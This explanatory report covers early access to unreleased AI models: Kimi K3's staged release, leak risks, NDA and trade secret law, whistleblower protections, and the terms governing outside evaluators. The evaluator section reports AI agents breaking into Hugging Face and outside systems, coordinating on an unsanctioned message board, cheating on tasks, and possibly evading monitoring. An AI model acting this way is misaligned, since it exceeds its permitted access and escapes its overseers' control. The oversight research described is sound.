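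Selected partners tested the vLLM code that was about to become public. Each partner needed approval from both Moonshot and the vLLM team, which for this purpose included Inferact, a company that leads much of the engine's development. According to vLLM (2026), this arrangement gave the team feedback from production systems without distributing the unreleased files widely. Neither side has published its approval criteria, the number of partners or the terms the partners accepted.

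Baseten, one of the partners, received the weights from Moonshot and unreleased engine builds from the vLLM and SGLang teams. Its engineers first got K3 to produce a token, then ran Moonshot's verifier. They reran the verifier to check that they had not introduced errors as they made the model faster. They also fixed faults in how SGLang handled tool calls.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as promised, and both engines supported the model that day. OpenRouter already offered it from seven providers when Willison wrote about the release that day.

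Some problems remained at launch despite the extra time. vLLM shipped with prefix caching off by default for K3 because the new design was still changing. vLLM also warned that K3 occasionally wrote tool calls in a form the parser did not recognise, so the user got an empty result. The launch-day package for one type of AMD chip lacked fixes that some features needed, according to the installation guide in vLLM's *Kimi K3*.

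Umans was not one of Moonshot's early-access partners and downloaded the K3 weights with everyone else on 27 July. It had the model running as a test service by the end of that day and opened it to all customers on 1 August. It needed the days in between because its first setup could safely handle only two agents' sessions at a time. Even so, early access seems to have given Moonshot's partners a lead of only about five days over a capable outsider.

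Umans credits its quick start to the vLLM and SGLang teams, who had prepared their engines in advance. A developer worried about leaks could therefore give only the engine teams early access to the weights and let providers start on launch day. The developer would lose some testing, since partners such as Baseten find faults that the engine teams miss. Customers would also have fewer hosts to choose from in the first few days. That would have been a problem for K3, because Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the announcement when demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

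### Why Moonshot announced K3 before releasing the weights

vLLM had proposed the gap between the announcement and the weights. Before an announcement, a developer is still finishing its own products, safety work and documentation, so the date and the model itself may change. If the weights have to come out at the same moment, the engine team must work towards a moving deadline and may end up testing a version that nobody will download.

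If the developer leaves a gap before releasing the weights, it can launch its own service first and then freeze the final checkpoint, configuration and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The engine team gets a fixed period to test those exact files, and the public gets a specific release date. vLLM benefits from this arrangement, so it is not a neutral judge, but the Azure fault shows why it is worth testing the final model and engine together. Moonshot also benefited, because it controlled the supply of K3 for 11 days.

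Moonshot followed the same public sequence three months later with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model through its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the company met that date. The 12-day gap was almost the same as for K3.

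vLLM again had day-zero support, which required new code because K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention, a method that looks back at only some of the earlier text. It is unclear whether partners again needed approval from both sides. Some arrangements had become permanent by then. Two days after K3's weights came out, Together AI (2026) announced a partnership that would put every future open Moonshot model on its platform at launch.

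### What an early leak would still cost

An early announcement makes leaked information much less valuable. From 16 July, anyone could read about K3's size, main design features and planned release date. A leak like the one that revealed the design of gpt-oss would have added little, and there was less left to bet on in a prediction market. Anyone curious about K3 could also try it through Moonshot's API, without needing a leaked copy.

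But the announcement also revealed that a valuable file existed and that other companies probably had it. Two days before the release, 230 people had signed up on Hugging Face's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026). In its launch post, vLLM thanked NVIDIA, AMD and four inference partners: Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal. With the vLLM and SGLang teams, that makes at least eight outside groups, though some may not have had the weights.

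Suppose ten people in each of the eight groups could copy the file and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it. Both figures are invented, but they would make the chance of at least one leak 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 8%. A surprise launch with the same amount of testing would give just as many people access to the file, so the announcement increases the temptation to leak but not the number of people who can.

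If the weights leak a few days early, the harm depends on what the developer had left to do. The leaked copy may lack the final fixes, and people will judge the model by it. Outsiders would probably also run it on unfinished software, and might be unable to tell the software's faults from the model's. This would have been a small problem for K3. The smallest single server that can run it has eight NVIDIA B300 chips, so few people could have tried a leaked copy before the official one replaced it. A model that fits on a laptop would spread much faster.

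A leak can also spoil the launch for partners that kept the secret, if a rival offers the model first. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. This gives partners some protection, because a large provider would take a legal risk by serving a leaked copy. Moonshot might have lost some sales to smaller hosts, but it was already turning new subscribers away.

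Unfinished safety testing is the most serious concern, because the harm can last. On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, the British and American government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write working attacks. Moonshot could still have delayed the release in response, although there is no sign that it considered doing so. It could not have done this if the weights had already leaked, and users can remove the safeguards from open weights, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

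The version that leaks also matters. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If a partner had received and leaked the unrestricted version, attackers could have kept using the stronger model after the official release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the larger model as a test, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt oss* reports that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. A version made for such a test should never go to an inference provider.

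Before any provider receives the weights, a developer should therefore finish the tests that could change its decision to publish. In the meantime, engine teams can use the configuration file, with random numbers in place of the weights, to write most of the code and roughly estimate its speed. They need the real weights only to check the model's answers.

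## Writing the confidentiality terms

An NDA gives the developer a contract claim against the partner that signed it. It also helps the developer prove that an unreleased model was a trade secret, which can give the developer a claim against people who did not sign the NDA. Developers rarely publish their early-access agreements, so the best guides to drafting one are trade secret law, recent lawsuits and past leaks.

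### What trade secret law requires

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Almost any business or technical information qualifies as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not easily discover it by proper means. The weights of a good unreleased model clearly have such value. Whether the developer took reasonable measures depends partly on how it dealt with its partners.

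Sharing a secret with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential can end its legal protection. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public AI tool. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, she had voluntarily shared the ideas with OpenAI by using the tool, and OpenAI had no duty to keep them confidential. The same reasoning could hurt a developer that sends a checkpoint to a friendly company before the company signs a non-disclosure agreement.

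A developer can also lose a secret by publishing it. CreateAI, formerly a self-driving truck company, sued a rival partly over the arrangement of sensors on its trucks. A Texas appeals court found that the arrangement was not secret because CreateAI had shown the sensors' positions in a 2022 investor presentation, according to National Law Review's *Texas Court of Appeals Affirms Business Court’s Denial of Trade Secret Injunction*. The case fell under Texas law, which has a similar test. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its launch post gave the number of layers in a closed-weight model. An open-weight developer gives up secrecy in the weights when it releases them, but its unpublished checkpoints and training methods can stay secret.

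The European Union's trade secrets directive defines trade secrets in much the same way but has broader exceptions. According to EUR-Lex's summary of the directive, a court must reject a claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, or who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. The DTSA's exception covers only confidential reports to officials or lawyers, and court filings made under seal. The same disclosure to a newspaper could therefore be lawful in France but unlawful in the United States.

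### Defining what is confidential

Courts have rejected vague trade secret claims, which is a risk for developers who define everything they share as confidential so that nothing gets left out. In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Applied Predictive Technologies, a software company that accused a competitor of taking 14 trade secrets, including deployment guides and briefing materials for partners. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) reports that the company's descriptions of these secrets were too general. xAI had a similar problem in March, when it tried to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had mostly offered generalisations about the industry, according to EACCNY, a business association.

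A precise NDA makes it easier to describe the secret in court later, although neither case was about the wording of an NDA. The agreement should list the weights (including every checkpoint and any quantised or retrained copy), the configuration file and other design details, the outputs, the test results, and the model's existence, name and release date. It should also cover web addresses and internal names, which helped outsiders find Mythos. The parties can use a code name throughout in case the agreement itself leaks.

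These items need protection for different lengths of time. The duty to keep a closed model's weights confidential should last as long as the weights remain secret. If it ended after two years, the partner could argue that it was then free to do as it liked with its copy. The model's name needs protection only until the announcement. Moonshot's release schedule for Kimi K3 would have required two embargo dates, 16 July for the model's existence and 27 July for the weights.

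An embargo clause should give the hour and time zone when the embargo ends and name the person who can change them. It should also cover what happens if somebody else leaks the news first. NDAs usually exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, so a partner might think it could confirm a leaked name or add details. A developer that wants partners to stay silent until launch, even after a leak, has to say so in the clause.

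Outputs are harder to deal with. A law firm that tests a model on its own contracts will want to keep the outputs, and the Sora artists resented needing OpenAI's permission to show their own work. A fair compromise is to let partners keep their outputs and use them internally right away, then publish them after launch. A developer can reasonably ask partners to keep test results private until launch too. Permanent control over unfavourable results is harder to justify, especially when they come from independent evaluators, who need their own publication rights.

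Labels help too, if they identify the owner. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that one of its former engineers showed a slide marked "confidential" during a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. The judge was not persuaded that OpenAI's staff knew from the label that they were seeing xAI's trade secrets. As Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains, the word could have referred to the engineer's own promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment process private. A label on a model file should give the developer's name (or an agreed code name) and the date of the agreement.

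### What the partner may do with the model

The agreement should state the purpose of the access, such as adapting an inference engine or testing a coding product. Under the DTSA, a person who has accepted a duty to limit the use of a secret can be liable for using it in other ways, even without disclosing it. A provider that received weights for testing and served them to paying customers could therefore face a trade secret claim as well as a contract claim. The permitted use should be broader for customers than for an engine team, because customers find unexpected strengths and faults by trying tasks that nobody planned.

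Some uses need an explicit ban because the law may not forbid them. The DTSA treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret, so a developer that does not want testers to work out a model's dimensions from log-probabilities should prohibit this in the agreement. The agreement should also ban distillation. American courts have not explicitly decided whether distillation violates trade secret law, and copyright may not apply because distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its text, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

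A ban on training any model on the unreleased model's outputs would be too broad for some partners. Inference providers often speed up their service by training a small helper model, usually on the large model's outputs, to guess the large model's next few tokens. The agreement can allow this on condition that the helper runs only alongside the original model and that the provider deletes both together.

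A ban on running benchmarks can make early access useless. Harvey, for example, got early access to Claude Opus 4.6 to run its legal benchmark. It makes more sense to restrict publishing results before launch, when the model may still change. The permitted-use clause is also the right place to forbid people from using what they learn to trade shares or place bets.

### Who may know

When a company signs an NDA, its employees do not automatically become parties to it, and some may never hear of it. A developer can ask the partner to keep a list of the people with access and have each one sign a one-page undertaking. The undertaking states what employees may not share, and it can give the developer a direct claim against them. This takes some administration at a large partner, so a developer might require the undertaking only from people who can access the weights and accept a general briefing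 for the rest. The clause should forbid disclosure to anyone not on the list, even in private, which would close the gap in vLLM's promise.

Access also has to end when someone leaves the project. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026. Apple had staff agreements, annual training, code-named projects and restricted file stores, according to Mondaq's *Tools Of The Trade (Secrets)*, but it alleges that a departing engineer kept a company laptop and used it to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. OpenAI argues that Apple did not properly test whether it had cut off former employees' access. The court has not decided who is right. A developer can avoid the same argument by requiring the partner to close an account within a day of somebody's departure and then try the old login.

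Subcontractors need their own clause, since the outsiders who used Mythos got in through a contractor's credentials. The developer can ban subcontractors, approve each one, or let the partner choose any that accept the same terms in writing. Individual approval is the best default for anyone who can reach the weights. That includes companies the partner may not think of as subcontractors, such as the owner of the data centre where it rents servers. In any case, the partner should be liable for its subcontractors' mistakes, so it has a reason to choose them carefully.

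This clause should also cover public chatbots. An employee who pastes an unreleased model's design notes into a personal chatbot account may be disclosing them to a company with no duty to keep them secret, as the claimant in *Trinidad* did. The agreement can limit the partner to AI tools whose terms promise confidentiality and forbid training on what users enter.

### Security, audit and deletion

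A promise of "reasonable security" is difficult to enforce. Both sides have something to check if the agreement includes a schedule that names the servers, requires a separate account for each person and states how long the partner must keep its logs. The schedule also helps show that the developer took reasonable measures. It should allow for changes, because an engine team may need another type of chip halfway through the work.

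Partners tend to resist audits because their servers may also hold other customers' data. The developer can usually settle for the right to see the access logs for its own model and to have an independent auditor inspect the machines that hold it. An audit right is worth little if the developer never uses it, so a short inspection before the weights arrive is better than a broad power to inspect later.

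The deletion clause should cover backups, quantised copies and earlier checkpoints, and set a deadline. A signed certificate of deletion does not prove that every copy is gone, but a false one would strengthen the developer's case. Courts can also add pressure to delete. In 2025 a judge barred a former xAI engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that the trade secrets the engineer held had been deleted, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. The clause needs an exception for records that must be kept by law or that support a report to an authority. Without one, a developer could use the clause to make testers destroy evidence.

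### Notice of a breach and remedies

A partner should have to report a suspected breach within hours, to a named person who answers at weekends. If the clause applies only to confirmed breaches, the partner may spend a week investigating while a stolen login still works. The developer can encourage early reports by promising not to end the agreement over an honest mistake that the partner reports promptly. (Duties to tell governments about a leak are separate and come from statutes.)

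If a leak occurs, the developer will want compensation and a court order to stop further disclosure. NDAs often include the partner's agreement that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which is normally a condition for such an order. This helps, but a judge can still disagree. CreateAI failed to get an order partly because it had left the American trucking market and only licensed its technology, so the court thought money could make up for any loss. It also had too little evidence, since suspicion and a rival's quick success did not prove misappropriation.

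Under the DTSA, a court can award the owner's actual loss plus any further gain to the person responsible, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so an award of $5 million could become $15 million, plus legal fees. But Meta and Mistral would have struggled to prove that they lost any money. Agreeing a sum in advance for each type of breach avoids this problem if the sum is a realistic estimate of the loss. Courts may refuse to enforce one that is really a punishment. Small partners will also want a cap on their liability, which the developer can accept for accidental leaks but not for deliberate ones.

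A developer needs evidence linking a leak to a partner before suing that partner, because a weak lawsuit can be expensive. After the judge dismissed xAI's case, OpenAI asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. The right to cut off access is often more useful than any claim for damages, because the developer can use it the same day.

Criminal penalties may not apply to every leak. Theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the person intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret. A person who posts weights on 4chan for attention might not have had that intent.

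### People who never signed

A stranger who downloads leaked weights hasn't signed the developer's NDA, so they can't breach it, but trade secret law may still apply. The DTSA makes a person liable for acquiring a secret if they knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained it by improper means, which include breaking a duty of secrecy. Using or disclosing the secret with similar knowledge is also unlawful. Anyone who downloads a file advertised as a leaked model has good reason to suspect that it was obtained improperly. The EU directive also covers people who ought to have known.

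In June 2026, however, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Lin held that acquiring a secret requires active conduct, and that OpenAI had only passively received any secrets the engineer revealed in the recruiting presentation. By this reasoning, someone who opens an unsolicited email with a model attached has probably not misappropriated it, while someone who seeks out a torrent probably has. The first person could still become liable by running the model after learning where it came from. This is one trial judge's view, and the case was not about model weights.

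The claim against strangers weakens as the file spreads. Once thousands of people have the weights, a company that finds them a month later can argue that they are no longer secret. The original leaker remains liable, but may be anonymous or unable to pay. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order officers to seize copied material without warning the person who has it. The developer must show, among other things, that this person actually has the secret and would otherwise hide or destroy it, and the developer must not have publicised its request. This could work if a departing engineer has the weights on a disk, but not if they are already being shared by torrent. The DTSA applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is American or a US permanent resident, or if somebody did part of it in the United States.

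Copyright would work better against people who never signed the agreement, because it does not depend on secrecy or on what they knew. But copyright may not protect weights at all. American copyright requires a human author, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may fail this test. An automatic training process sets the weights, whereas programmers write source code by hand. Weights are also functional, and copyright protects expression, not the way something works.

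Developers may not own the copyright in their models' weights. They choose the data, the training method and the settings, but *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether these choices are enough to make them authors. The paper also considers whether weights are a compressed version of the training data. If they are, copyright in the data would extend to the weights, but it would often belong to the writers and artists whose work the developer used. A developer that relied on this argument against a leaker might therefore help people who want to sue it. A closed-weight developer is safer relying on secrecy and a good contract than on copyright.

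### What an NDA cannot forbid

A developer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop certain reports to the authorities. Some laws prevent the developer from suing the person who reports, and others prevent an employer from punishing them. A tester may have only one of these protections.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTSA immunity | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
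| US securities rules | Any individual | A possible securities violation | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A violation of law | Government agencies; responsible people at work |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger; a violation of SB 53 | The state Attorney General; federal authorities; responsible colleagues |
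| US laws on federal contractors | Employees of federal contractors and subcontractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; some violations of law | Members of Congress, among others |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, the self-employed, and staff of contractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities; the public in limited cases |

The U.S. Code requires employers to mention the DTSA immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the DTSA. A developer should put the notice in every individual undertaking, including those signed by a partner's staff. The immunity applies to liability under trade secret law, but its text does not mention claims for breach of contract, so the NDA should expressly make the same exception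 for those claims.

The exception for reporting to the authorities should not depend on the developer's permission. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

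SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, protects developers' own staff. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic danger, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this might include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. A danger is catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though the employee can also sue.

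Whistleblower law leaves a gap for outside testers. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover independent contractors, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

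The EU's whistleblower directive covers many more people, including the self-employed and anyone who works under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. The AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of its own rules since 2 August 2026. But AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, says the protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law, and artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement the protection.

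### When a tester finds a danger and the developer stays silent

Suppose a large American developer hires a testing company in California to examine an unreleased model under an NDA that covers all test results. One of the company's employees finds that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company reports this to the developer, which thanks it, releases the model and publishes a safety report that omits the finding.

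The tester's rights depend heavily on whether the developer has broken a law. Releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal. But SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so a safety report that omits a finding of such a risk could be a violation. The DTSA immunity covers reports of a suspected violation, so the tester does not have to be certain that one occurred.

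The tester can therefore take the finding to a lawyer, then report it in confidence to California's Attorney General. New York's Attorney General also runs a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The tester can describe the finding in detail but should use only material they obtained legitimately, because the immunity does not excuse breaking into files.

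California's general whistleblower law probably stops the testing company from dismissing its employee for reporting a violation. It would not protect a self-employed tester, and nothing in SB 53 stops the developer from dropping the testing company. If the testing company works under a federal contract or subcontract, its employees may have further protection, including for reports to Congress. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) lists a substantial and specific danger to public safety among the protected subjects, so a tester reporting such a danger would not need to identify a broken law.

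An outside tester has less protection if the developer has said nothing false and broken no rule. The DTSA immunity then does not apply, and SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger does not cover outside testers. The tester's best course may be to send the full finding to the developer's safety staff. This doesn't breach the NDA, because the secret belongs to the developer, and SB 53 allows those staff to take the finding to the Attorney General.

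A tester in Europe would have a clearer way to report concerns. If the developer offers the model there, the tester, even a contractor, can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It can demand documents, test the model itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A tester in California could send the same report but should not count on European protection against retaliation.

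Telling a journalist is much riskier. The DTSA immunity does not cover disclosures to the press, so an American tester who describes the finding to a reporter could face both a trade secret claim and a contract claim. Speaking off the record changes only the chance of being identified. The immunity would not ordinarily cover a disclosure to a private safety organisation either, because such an organisation is not a government official. In October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays the Wall Street Journal's report). OpenAI has not said what they shared.

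Telling the public directly carries the same legal risk in the United States. The tester can discuss what the developer has already published and argue for better testing in general, but cannot safely reveal the result. The EU directive protects public disclosure in some cases, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger. Even then, the tester should say what kind of help the model gives but leave out the prompts, which would show others how to get it.

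A developer can spare its testers most of this uncertainty by adding a paragraph to the NDA. The paragraph could allow any tester, employed or not, to report a serious danger to a named authority even if the developer has broken no law, and promise a written reply to each such finding within, say, ten working days. The developer would give up little secrecy because the authority would receive the report in confidence. The tester would also have less reason to call a journalist.

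## Giving evaluators and governments access

Confidentiality is harder to manage with evaluators than with other recipients of unreleased models. An inference provider can do its job while staying silent until launch, but an evaluator's job is to tell others, such as the public or a government, whether a model is dangerous. If it can never share its findings, it is useful only to the developer. Yet the evaluator depends on the developer for the model, internal data and often computing power, and a developer that dislikes one report can choose a different evaluator for the next one.

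A fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of a model's training, for example, could help a rival copy it and also explain why it misbehaves. A Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

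### How much evaluators get to see

An evaluator with only an API can measure what a model is able to do, but may still have to rely on the developer's figures. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted neither figure, and relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

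METR also warned that this kind of testing could not show whether a later, better-behaved model had merely learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. Checking that would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

The length of access can also change the findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they substantially revised their report each time (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, selected by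 a simple search for agents that had used the unsanctioned message board, which let them estimate for the first time that they had seen over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI limited both the time and the subject of the investigation. It restricted the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and the later part of their attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They interviewed nine researchers but could not run the main model involved.

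Anthropic offered METR broader terms for an investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. It agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

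On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, the company announced that outside groups could assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no access terms.

OpenAI named the four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would place six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR would study misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,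 the blogger thezvi reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

These arrangements give assessors less access than employees have, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

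### Who controls the report

A veto over publication gives the developer the most control. Anthropic had one over a review of the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report, and could also redact any part of the text. It did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But outsiders cannot judge from published reviews how often developers block them, because a blocked review is not published.

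OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer that wants to check only for confidential material can easily write that limit into the agreement.

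For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact other non-public information, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also commented on the rest of the draft, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Unlike marked redactions, a softened sentence gives readers no sign that the text was changed.

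The heaviest known redactions are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

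METR nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much development was speeding up.

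In October 2026 Anthropic said that it was developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR's embedded team is in the third, with similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic may therefore be able to block some reports described as "independently evaluated" but not others.

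OpenAI's terms for Apollo include an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one employee, but it is likely to discourage staff from raising problems that leave no written record.

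Transluce has a stricter publishing limit. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, even if one is the most dangerous it tests. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see those results.

| Evaluation | Access | Developer's power over the report | What the evaluator can reveal about the terms |
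|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | API, including chain of thought | Approval required | That OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Scope and main terms |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Veto; could redact anything | That Anthropic had these powers and did not redact |
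| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | About 11 weeks; internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to an employee's | Narrow redactions; no veto on findings | Scope and limits; can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months | Can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Limits on access, and the effect of redactions |
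| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Can ask to redact; no results on internal-only models | What access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

### The argument for confidentiality

METR defends confidentiality agreements. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that it is very reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental disclosures.

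This argument assumes that the best evidence of danger is in material developers do not publish, such as transcripts and training records, and that developers will share this material only if they can keep it from rivals and attackers. If both assumptions are true, an evaluator that refuses to keep anything secret will see less, and the public will learn less.

The Hugging Face investigation strongly supports the claim about evidence, since nobody working from outside OpenAI could have reconstructed the 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged. The claim about developers' willingness to share is true only while access is voluntary. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can demand documents from a developer without offering the developer control over the findings.

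Some details should stay private no matter who holds them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for data on biological or chemical weapons and methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The exceptions also cover test questions, because the tests would be useless if the questions ended up in future models' training data.

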